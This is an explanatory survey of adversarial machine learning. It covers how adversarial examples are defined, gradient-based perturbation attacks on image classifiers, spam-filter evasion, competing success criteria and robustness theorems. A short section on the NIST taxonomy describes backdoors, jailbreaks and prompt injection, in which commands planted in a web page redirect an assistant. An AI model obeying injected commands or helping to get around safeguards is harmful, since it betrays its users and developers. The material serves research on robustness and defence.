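# What counts as an adversarial attack in machine learning: definitions, kinds of attack and threat models

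## Background: models, altered inputs and kinds of attack

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to make the model behave in a way its owner does not want. In the best-known attacks, the attacker changes the model's input and leaves the model itself alone. For example, a spammer rewords an advertisement until a filter passes it as ordinary mail, or a researcher changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, and an image classifier mislabels it as an ostrich. More recent work deals largely with requests worded to make a chatbot write something its developer trained it to refuse.

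In the broad sense, an adversarial input is an input that an attacker makes to cause unwanted behaviour. Researchers have also proposed narrower definitions that require, for instance, a small change to an input or an outright mistake by the model.

### Classifiers and language models

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write it as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, which maps a list of m numbers to one of k labels. For an image, the list holds the brightness of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, has m = 784 (28 × 28 pixels) and k = 10. ImageNet, a collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels in its usual form.

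Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose constants (the weights) are learned from labelled examples. The last step turns k raw scores z₁, …, z_k into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k)). The classifier then returns the label with the highest probability. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write C(x) for that label and C\*(x) for the correct one. Anyone with the network can compute C(x), but C\*(x) has to come from another source, usually a person who looked at the image.

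A language model differs in that it defines a probability distribution over all the texts that could follow a prompt. The software draws one text from that distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text so far and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

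Temperature is a number T that divides every score before the softmax. A T below 1 gives more probability to the highest-scoring token, and a T above 1 spreads probability more evenly. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets 73% of the probability at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling. With ordinary sampling, the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, whereas an ordinary classifier gives the same image the same label every time.

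### Perturbations and distances

A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to an original input. For an image x, it is a list of numbers, r, with one entry per pixel, and the model receives x + r. The size of r must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and get the label "dog". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this is not an interesting attack. Researchers therefore fix an admissible set of inputs that the attacker may submit. For images, they usually define this set by a maximum distance from the original.

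Two distances matter most. The largest change to any pixel, written L∞, is

max(|x₁ − x′₁|, …, |x_m − x′_m|),

where x′ is the altered image. The straight-line distance, written L2, is Pythagoras's theorem in m dimensions:

√((x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (x_m − x′_m)²).

Largest change and straight-line distance can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Suppose an attacker shifts every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1. The largest change is 0.1, and the straight-line distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If the attacker instead turns only one pixel from black to white, both distances are 1. The first image is therefore closer to the original by largest change but farther from it by straight-line distance. Image researchers commonly limit the largest change to 8/255, which is eight brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

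Neither distance accurately measures what people notice. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and decline to rank the measures; they use them because earlier attacks and defences did. Outside images, the limit on the attacker often isn't based on distance. Someone who disguises a malicious program needs the altered file to remain malicious, however different it looks. Rando and colleagues note that researchers studying language models almost always let the attacker submit any text.

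### How a gradient points to the right change

Small random changes to an input seldom cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST with two small networks that made no errors on their training images. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Perturbations computed for each network caused an error on every image, even though their average size was only about 0.06 per pixel, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

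A network's loss measures how far its output is from a given label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input image has one entry per pixel, showing how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker who wants a wrong answer brightens the pixels with positive entries and darkens those with negative ones.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the procedure down to one step:

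x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J).

Here J is the loss for the correct label, ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the image, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly ε, so the largest change is ε. The method changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image network at the time, gave to a photograph. It used ε = 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

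Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough by starting with a model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The change to each input stays at ε however large the image is, but the change to the total grows with n. For an image of 100,000 numbers and ε = 0.007, the total rises by 700 times the average size of a weight. They argued that neural networks behave enough like this model to share the weakness, and they took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence.

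Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove something close to this for convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with random weights and two possible outputs. With probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the output. For typical inputs, the step is of the order of the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. With 10,000 values, that is about a hundredth of the input's length, up to a constant factor, and essentially no smaller change could work in general. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how their widths grow, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the popular ReLU. It also covers only untrained networks, which have not learned to give correct answers, but it shows that the weakness can be present before training.

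### From spam filters to photographs

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first work on adversarial machine learning to 2004, in spam filtering. Many papers instead date the subject to the discovery that image networks have this weakness, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.

Many spam filters of the time simply added up word scores. A naive Bayes filter scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and flags a message if the total passes a threshold. Spammers learned to add innocent words and to break up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a game between an adversary and a classifier. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total under the threshold, and makes them only if getting through is worth more than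 they cost. The classifier then adjusts to that strategy. The changes can be visible, but the attacker has an economic reason to limit them, since a message that is too garbled won't sell anything.

When a filter adds up word scores, an attacker can see from the scores which words to change. Nonlinear models, which don't simply add up scores, seemed safer for a while. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the files against a nonlinear classifier. Biggio and Roli write that Biggio and other colleagues then realised that the gradient can be used to find the influential features of a nonlinear model too, and used it to evade such classifiers, including neural networks. They add that Šrndić and Laskov later adopted this attack and showed that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable,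 which means the earlier success rate was low because the attack was weak.

Szegedy and colleagues developed a similar method in the same year while trying to understand what image networks learn. They searched for the smallest change, measured by straight-line distance, that would give an image a label of their choosing. The changes they found were nearly invisible, although they had expected to see changes to the object or its background. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a well-known image network, labelled every altered picture an ostrich, and the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness steps out of 255. Szegedy and colleagues named such images "adversarial examples", a term still used today.

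The two groups had different aims, which still affect how people measure attacks. People studying how sensitive a network is look for the smallest change that alters the label. Those testing a spam filter or malware detector assume that the attacker will change the input as much as the limits allow, so they look for the most confident mistake within those limits. Biggio and Roli think the second approach is right for security, and regard the idea that adversarial examples must be minimally altered as another misconception.

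### Attacks on inputs among other attacks

Changing an input is only one way to attack a model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they happen and partly by the attacker's objective. The stages are training and deployment, when people use the finished model. The attacker may aim to damage the model's availability to its users, its integrity (whether it does what its owner intends) or the privacy of its data and design. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth objective, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

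| Objective | Attacks during training | Attacks after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Poisoning that degrades the model for everyone | Inputs that make the model slow or costly to run |
| Integrity | Targeted poisoning, backdoors | Evasion by altered inputs, prompt injection |
| Privacy | Backdoors in generative models | Membership inference, data reconstruction, model extraction |
| Misuse (generative models only) | Poisoning that plants a way around safeguards | Jailbreaks |

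Poisoning means tampering with the training data or the model's weights. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that teaches the model to misbehave when a certain pattern appears, so the attacker usually has to act twice, planting the backdoor during training and triggering it after deployment. In a privacy attack, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference), what the data contained (reconstruction), or how the model works (extraction). The attacker may do this by sending ordinary inputs and studying the answers.

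NIST calls the attacks on spam filters and photographs described above "evasion". Biggio and Roli drew a similar grid eight years earlier but left the cell for availability attacks after deployment empty. Inputs that waste a model's time and energy now belong in that cell. They are hard to fit into any definition based on wrong answers, since the model may return the right label but take far too long to do so.

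Real attackers often evade models with simpler methods than those studied in research. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had set aside as uncertain. The investigators found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign of the optimisation methods common in the academic literature.

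A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection is an input that exploits the way untrusted text is combined with instructions from a more trusted party, such as an application's designer. Prompt injection is possible because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a web page that an assistant reads for a user can contain its own commands. The categories overlap because an injected command may also be a jailbreak.

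### What a claim of an attack has to settle

Goodfellow and colleagues reported that their one-step method raised a classifier's error rate to 99.9%. The number is informative because they also answered five questions that anyone making a claim about another attack needs to answer.

- What may the attacker change? Every pixel, by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is plainly visible, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. A jailbreak usually comes with no limit of this kind.
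- What counts as success? Any label other than the digit's correct one. With free text, a person or another model has to judge whether the output is harmful, and Rando and colleagues regard that judgement as subjective.
- On which inputs? The MNIST test set, which the researchers did not pick for the attack. A success on one chosen image, or one chosen request, would be a much weaker claim.
- On which model? A shallow softmax classifier. On a maxout network, a kind of deep neural network, the same step gave an error rate of 89.4%. Commercial language models raise a further difficulty, because their providers often update them without notice and a later test under the same name may involve a different system.
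- With what access? Full access, since the attacker computes the gradient from the model's own weights. NIST calls this a white-box attack, and places at the other end of the scale the black-box attacker, who knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs.

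## Intent, small changes and mistakes

Researchers identify adversarial inputs by three features: an attacker designed the input, it differs little from a normal one, and the model gets it wrong. The photographs that AlexNet labelled as ostriches had all three. Many other inputs have only one or two, and definitions differ on whether these count as adversarial. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) wrote that the field had no accepted definition, and that usage had shifted since he coined the term "adversarial examples" while co-writing Szegedy and colleagues' paper.

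### Four definitions

Goodfellow prefers a definition from a 2017 OpenAI blog post that he co-wrote, in which adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The change can be of any size, and the attacker need not succeed. A mistake is a departure from correct behaviour, not from human perception. He accepts that human labels may be the best available guide to what an image shows, but people fall for optical illusions, and ideally a machine would be harder to fool than a person.

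Papers on image classifiers more often build smallness into the definition. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field, write it as an optimisation problem. Given an image x that the model f correctly labels l, find the image x′ that

minimises ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) = l′ and l′ ≠ l,

with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1. The double bars stand for whichever distance the researcher has chosen. Taken literally, only the nearest image with a different label qualifies, and Serban and colleagues concede that this condition does not always hold. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers follow a looser rule: the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may change it by up to a fixed limit ε, and tries to cause an error.

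The glossary of the NIST taxonomy defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" once the model is in use. This definition requires a change and a bad result, but the change can be large. The body of the document is less consistent. In one passage, Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial examples as similar to the original and as producing the prediction the attacker chose. In another, they write only that such inputs are often imperceptible.

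The EU's AI Act defines adversarial examples by intent. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate, it lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls "adversarial examples" or "model evasion". This wording is close to Goodfellow's definition and doesn't require the change to the input to be small or the attack to succeed. It dates from July 2024 and is quoted here from a copy of the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, reproduced by DATUREX, a data-protection firm in Dresden. A July 2026 amendment postponed the dates for high-risk systems, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the change.

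### Six test cases

The table applies these definitions to six inputs. Goodfellow's definition and the AI Act's share a column because they lead to the same results. In the last column, a mistake alone is enough for an input to count as adversarial.

| Input | Designed to cause a mistake | Small change that flips a correct label | NIST glossary | Any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photograph that the model gets wrong | Only if an attacker sought it out | No | No | Yes |
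| Random noise that flips a correct label | Only if an attacker added it | Yes, if within the limit | Yes, as worded | Yes |
| Failed attempt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Large visible sticker that causes an error | Yes | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Altered image that fools the model and also hurried people | Yes | Yes by distance, no if "small" means invisible | Yes | Yes |
| Input that slows the model but leaves the answer correct | No, unless slowness is a mistake | No | Arguably, as "misbehavior" | No |

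Goodfellow's example of a natural photograph is a picture he took of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading vision model gave it a single tag, "material". His family weren't sure that it was an apple, but they could tell it was fruit. He counts the picture as adversarial because he deliberately looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. If a shopper had taken the same picture for a recipe site, the model's tag would have been an ordinary error.

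An attacker can also look through ordinary test images for one that the model gets wrong, then submit it repeatedly. Goodfellow calls this a "test set attack". Nobody designed such an image in the usual sense, so his definition fits it only loosely. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, adopt the same definition, but their explanation fits better because it depends on whether an adversary supplied the input. Under either version, nobody can tell from the file alone whether it is adversarial, since two identical photographs can differ in status if different people sent them.

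Random noise raises the same difficulty because it can come from a worn camera sensor or from an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Serban and colleagues treat sensor noise of this kind as a robustness problem, not a security problem. The small-change formula covers both cases because it has no term for who made the change. NIST's glossary entry, read literally, also covers both, although Vassilev and colleagues exclude non-adversarial failures, such as plain inaccuracy, from their taxonomy.

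Researchers have stuck black and white shapes on road signs to make a classifier mislabel the signs. Anyone standing at the junction could see the shapes. They count as a small change only if the researcher measures size by the number of altered pixels and sets a high limit.

### Failed attempts and the 100% error rate

Goodfellow leaves success out of the definition so that researchers can report a model's error rate on adversarial examples. If an input had to fool the model to be called adversarial, that rate would always be 100%.

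Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, and one model gets 900 of them wrong while another gets 300 wrong. Their error rates are 90% and 30%, so the second model is harder to fool. If only the images that fool a model count as its adversarial examples, the first model has 900 and the second has 300. Each model gets all of its own adversarial examples wrong, so both error rates are 100% and no longer show which model is harder to fool.

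The argument is sound for that statistic, but other statistics can be used with a definition that requires success. Serban and colleagues describe two from Bastani and colleagues. Let ρ(x) be the smallest distance at which the model's label for x changes. "Adversarial frequency" is the share of ordinary inputs for which ρ(x) is at most ε, and "adversarial severity" is the average of ρ(x) over only those inputs. If five images have distances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, and ε is 0.10, the frequency is 60% and the severity is about 0.06. Neither figure is fixed in advance, because both are calculated over original images rather than successful attacks.

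But researchers usually can't compute ρ(x) exactly. Instead, they run an attack and see whether it finds an error within ε, so in practice they count failed attempts too. Goodfellow's usage suits that practice. Even the NIST taxonomy follows it in one example. Among real-world evasion attacks, Vassilev and colleagues list more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's identity checks in the second half of 2020 with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, without restricting the count to attempts that worked.

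### Images that also fool people in a hurry

Many descriptions of adversarial examples include a human observer, who either can't see the change or still gives the right answer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether people are a reliable reference point.

They computed perturbations that fooled ten image networks at once. They gave each network a first layer that blurs an image towards its edges, much as the eye does. The largest change to any pixel was 32 brightness steps out of 255 in the main test, four times the usual limit for images. People could see the change on the screen, but it did not alter what the picture showed. Thirty-eight volunteers then saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two classes: cat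 or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage.

Visible speckle might make any picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers also showed images with the same perturbation flipped upside down. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on them than on the control images. The evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes, where the average difference from the control only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05).

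In a further test, neither option was the right answer. A volunteer might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog", and have to choose between cat and dog. With a slightly larger perturbation, people in all three groups chose the researchers' target class more often than chance. So the perturbations pushed people towards a particular answer rather than just blurring the picture. People with unlimited time generally still saw the original class.

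Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the definition of an adversarial example should not require the change to be imperceptible or define a mistake as a departure from human judgement. If the change had to be imperceptible, nobody could make an adversarial example for a person, since changing a person's answer means changing what that person perceives. If a mistake were a departure from human judgement, people could never make one. Where a task has an objective answer, such as whether a number is prime, a model should give that answer rather than a hurried person's guess. For their photographs, the researchers took the correct answer to be the label people had given the unaltered original, which is one of several possible standards.

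### Small changes and real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues accept that small changes can fool networks, but they object to papers that present defences against such changes as security work. They grouped attackers by the inputs each is free to submit, then looked for real cases of each group. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers only want to follow the fight. A spammer can write any message that carries the advertisement. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which the attacker had to make a change that nobody could detect.

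The usual motivating example is a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants a crash could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to handle a missing sign even without an attacker.

The standard distance measures also fail to identify the changes that people miss. Gilmer and colleagues note that moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change for most images. They also attacked the leading MNIST defence of the time, which was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The defence failed on every image when they altered only the background and left the digit readable. A cruder attack, which drew one line at a random angle across the digit, needed a median of six tries to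 cause an error. Many defences also raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes them more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps submitting such images until one is misclassified.

One reply is that limiting the size of changes makes attack images easier to label. Testing a classifier on arbitrary images requires the correct label for each, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. Goodfellow describes the limit ε as a way around this. If a change is too small to turn a 4 into a 9, the altered image keeps the label of the original. A classifier that is right on every image must therefore give the same label to every image within ε of the original, and a single altered image that a model labels differently is enough to show that it fails this condition.

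On this view, ε should be as large as it can be without changing the correct label, whether or not people notice the change. Goodfellow measured the distances between MNIST digits of different classes. Leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s, the closest pair he reports is a 4 and a 9 whose largest pixel difference is 0.76. No image is within ε of both unless ε is at least 0.38, at which point the image halfway between them would get both labels. The common MNIST limit of 0.3 is below that.

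Straight-line distance works much less well here. The closest 4 and 9 are 2.83 apart, so the limit would have to stay under about 1.4. But adding 0.1 to every pixel moves an image by 2.8, even though it only creates a faint grey haze that leaves any digit readable. The choice of distance therefore determines how much of the space of images a researcher can test without new labels.

The reply justifies small changes as a test, but it doesn't support the security claims. A model can pass this test and still misclassify an image with a sticker on it or a line drawn across the digit. It is also hard to show that a model passes. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that turned out to be weaker than first reported because the original attacks had missed errors. A system can be secure even if its classifier fails the test, since a designer can add protection outside the classifier,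 as with a phone that checks a depth map as well as a photograph of the face. Robustness may also reduce accuracy. For one defended ImageNet model, Goodfellow calculates that the trade is worthwhile only if at least about 7.1% of its inputs come from an attacker, assuming that all errors are equally harmful.

Goodfellow himself calls the small-change game a toy that is useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical purposes. His co-authors expect a classifier to be easier to attack if it makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs. He replies that volume rarely matters, and that an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. For example, the one-step gradient method produces only one altered image for each original. A single image takes up no volume in the space of possible inputs, but most undefended networks are very likely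 to misclassify it.

### Whether the output has to change

The clearest example of this question is an input that only slows the model down. Vassilev and colleagues call this an energy-latency attack and say it works by cancelling the savings from hardware optimisation. The attacker needs only the ability to send inputs, and researchers have shown such attacks on both image and language tasks. Suppose a spam filter normally takes a hundredth of a second per message, but one message takes it a minute. The filter still correctly labels that message as spam, but the mail queued behind it is delayed.

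Goodfellow's definition covers that message only if "mistake" is read broadly enough to include slowness. The same is true of the AI Act's phrase about mistakes, although the Act's wider duty to resist attempts to alter a system's "performance" plausibly applies. NIST's availability category and the broad sense of an adversarial input both already cover the message.

An attack therefore does not have to change the output. The slow message did not change the label, and neither does a failed attempt. The photograph of the apple had no original to compare it with, so there was no earlier output to change.

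A change in output is not enough to make something an adversarial attack either. Noise from a worn sensor can flip a label with no attacker involved. If someone redraws a 3 as an 8, a model that changes its answer from 3 to 8 is working properly. An attack meant to cause a wrong answer succeeds only if the new output is wrong, which depends on the standard of comparison.

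## When a changed prediction is an error

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers compare a model's answer to an altered input with three different things. Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, h for the model and c for the correct labelling. The attacker picks x′ from the admissible set, and the attack counts as a success under

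- prediction change if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the model's answer differs from its answer on the original
- corrupted instance if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the model's answer differs from the correct answer for the original
- error region if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the model's answer differs from the correct answer for the altered input.

The name "corrupted instance" comes from treating x′ as a damaged copy of x, from which the model must recover x's label. The error region is the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, and the attacker tries to push an input into it. All three tests assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The corrupted-instance and error-region tests also assume that every input has one correct label, while the prediction-change test doesn't use correct labels. Neither assumption generally holds for a chatbot.

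The tests often agree. If the model was right about the original, then h(x) = c(x), so prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. If the alteration doesn't change the true label, then c(x′) = c(x), so corrupted instance and error region are the same test. Diochnos and colleagues call these assumptions initial correctness and truth proximity. Both hold when a network correctly labels a photograph of a cat and the attacker changes the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Some definitions require both. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), for example, requires an adversarial example to keep its true class and the model to be right on x and wrong on x′.

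### A rule with a missing condition

Suppose a bank should approve a payment only if the card is valid (x₁ = 1), the PIN is right (x₂ = 1) and the account holds enough money (x₃ = 1). The correct rule is c = x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃. The bank's model did not learn the third condition, so it computes h = x₁ AND x₂. It is wrong on only one of the eight possible inputs, (1,1,0).

| Original | Altered | h(x) | c(x) | h(x′) | c(x′) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
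|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | (0,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| (1,1,1) | (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| (1,1,0) | (1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| (1,1,0) | (1,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| (1,1,0) | (0,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No | No |

In the top row, the card becomes invalid and the model correctly refuses the payment, but the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests still count this as a successful attack. In the next row, the account is empty and the model approves the payment anyway. This is the only mistake that would cost the bank money, and only the error-region test detects it, because the model's answer should have changed but didn't.

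The other rows start from an input that the model already gets wrong. Even if that input is left unchanged, the corrupted-instance and error-region tests count it as a successful attack. Topping up the account makes the model's approval correct, but the corrupted-instance test still counts a success because it compares the approval with the old label. If the card becomes invalid instead, the model's answer changes from wrong to right, and the prediction-change test counts that as a success.

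The choice of definition changes how many inputs count as vulnerable. Suppose all eight inputs are equally likely and the attacker may flip one bit. The attacker can succeed from six of the eight under prediction change and corrupted instance, but from only four under error region. If the model is then corrected so that h = c, no inputs are vulnerable under error region, but four still count as vulnerable under each of the other two definitions, even though the model never makes a mistake.

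Prediction change can also make a model look much safer than it is. In an experiment by Diochnos and colleagues with AND rules over 100 bits, the learning algorithm starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1, and drops a requirement whenever a training example with the answer "yes" has a 0 in that place. If the correct rule requires only 20 of the bits to be 1, about one random string in a million is a "yes". The 7,232 training examples almost never include one, so the model keeps all 100 requirements. To change its answer on a random string, an attacker has to turn about 50 zeros into ones. But the attacker can cause an error by turning only about 10 zeros into ones, all among the 20 bits that matter, because the correct answer becomes "yes" while the model still answers "no".

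### The flipped-bits theorem

Diochnos and colleagues argue for the error-region test as the default because it is the only one of the three that guarantees the classifier has made a mistake. They use it to prove a limit on robustness that applies to any classifier with some errors, whatever the task. For uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits, an attacker who may flip about 117 bits (1.2%) can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%.

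The number comes from counting the ones in a random string of 10,000 bits, which has 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A classifier could be wrong on exactly the strings with at most 4,883 ones, which make up about 1% of all strings. Half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer, and an attacker can turn any of these into a string the classifier gets wrong by flipping at most 117 ones to zeros.

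No other arrangement of a classifier's mistakes is better for the defender. Strings with few ones form a ball around the all-zeros string. By an isoperimetric inequality, balls grow the least among sets of a given size when every string within one flip is added, just as a circle has the shortest boundary for its area. If the mistakes are scattered, more strings lie close to a mistake. With about 234 flips, the attacker can raise the error rate to 99%.

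The figure of 117 comes from a direct calculation for this length. Diochnos and colleagues prove a looser bound of 1.52√n for every length n, which gives 152 flips here.

The theorem only shows that a nearby mistake exists. Finding it may take more computation than any attacker has, and the definitions assume that the attacker knows both the model and the correct labelling. Photographs are also very different from random bits. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to many other distributions, including any in which the parts of the input are drawn independently. In these distributions, almost every input lies close to any set that holds half the probability. The paper left open whether this is true of natural images.

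The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors. A similar theorem about changed predictions would apply, since even a perfect classifier has to change its answer somewhere. Daniely and Mehalel's result on untrained networks is about changed predictions. It shows that a small change to the input flips the output, but not that the new output is wrong.

### Altered images that people relabel

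Researchers who limit changes to 8/255 per pixel usually assume that an image's true label stays the same. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. The network they trained set a record at the time by predicting the original label for 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Under the corrupted-instance test, the other 2,629 images counted as errors because the network's answer differed from the original label.

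Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then classified those 2,629 images. The researchers counted an image as still fitting its label if at least two of the four gave that label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same answer, which differed from the label, because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. As with the invalid card, the changed answer was correct. In the rest, no object was clearly visible, so it is hard to say what the correct answer would be.

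Without the 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score about 90% on the full attacked set, assuming they correctly label every image that the network did. A network that scored 100% would therefore be giving some images labels that people reject. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three human raters, all from the team. But every rater did at least 21% better on clean versions of the same images, so the attack clearly made them harder to recognise.

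The problem may get worse as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that images made to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people too. If faint noise no longer works, the attacker has to change what the picture shows.

### Inputs whose label changes while the prediction stays fixed

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, a paper on image classification, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an altered input whose true label has changed while the model's output has not. They call the more familiar kind, in which the output changes but the true label does not, perturbation-based. Models are vulnerable to perturbation-based examples when they respond too strongly to details that don't matter, and to invariance-based examples when they respond too weakly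 to details that do.

To find such inputs, they built an image network that can run backwards. Its last layer produces a long list of numbers, of which 1,000 are the scores for the ImageNet labels and the rest don't affect the decision. They combined the 1,000 scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, and ran the network backwards to produce an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, comparable to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a standard design. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on ResNet-152, a larger standard network.

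These images could differ from the original by any amount. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, object that this makes an attack on the final label trivial. Given a picture of an 8, the attacker could submit any other digit that the model happens to misread as an 8. They therefore keep the usual limit on the change. Their definition starts from an input x that the model gets right, and requires

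h(x′) = h(x), c(x′) ≠ c(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where c(x′) must be a real class, not "unrecognisable". Such an input always passes the error-region test and always fails the other two.

They tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program found the closest training image of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the digit towards it. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and ordinary digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

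With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the program changed the label of 21% of the digits. With a limit of 0.4 it changed 37%, and the hand edits changed 88%. Some labels changed at 0.3 even though Goodfellow's measurements of the distances between digits imply that two classes can overlap only from 0.38. He measured distances between images already in MNIST, and an altered 4 can look like a 9 to people without being close to any 9 in the collection.

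Tramèr and colleagues then tried their images on a model whose developers had proved that, for 87% of test images, it gives the original label to every version that changes no pixel by more than 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered within that limit, the model matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63%. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model's label would stay the same, and for many of these images the label should have changed.

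Defences against ordinary attacks made this problem worse. When a change of up to 0.3 led people to give an image a new label, an undefended network agreed with them 33% of the time, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size never did. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often.

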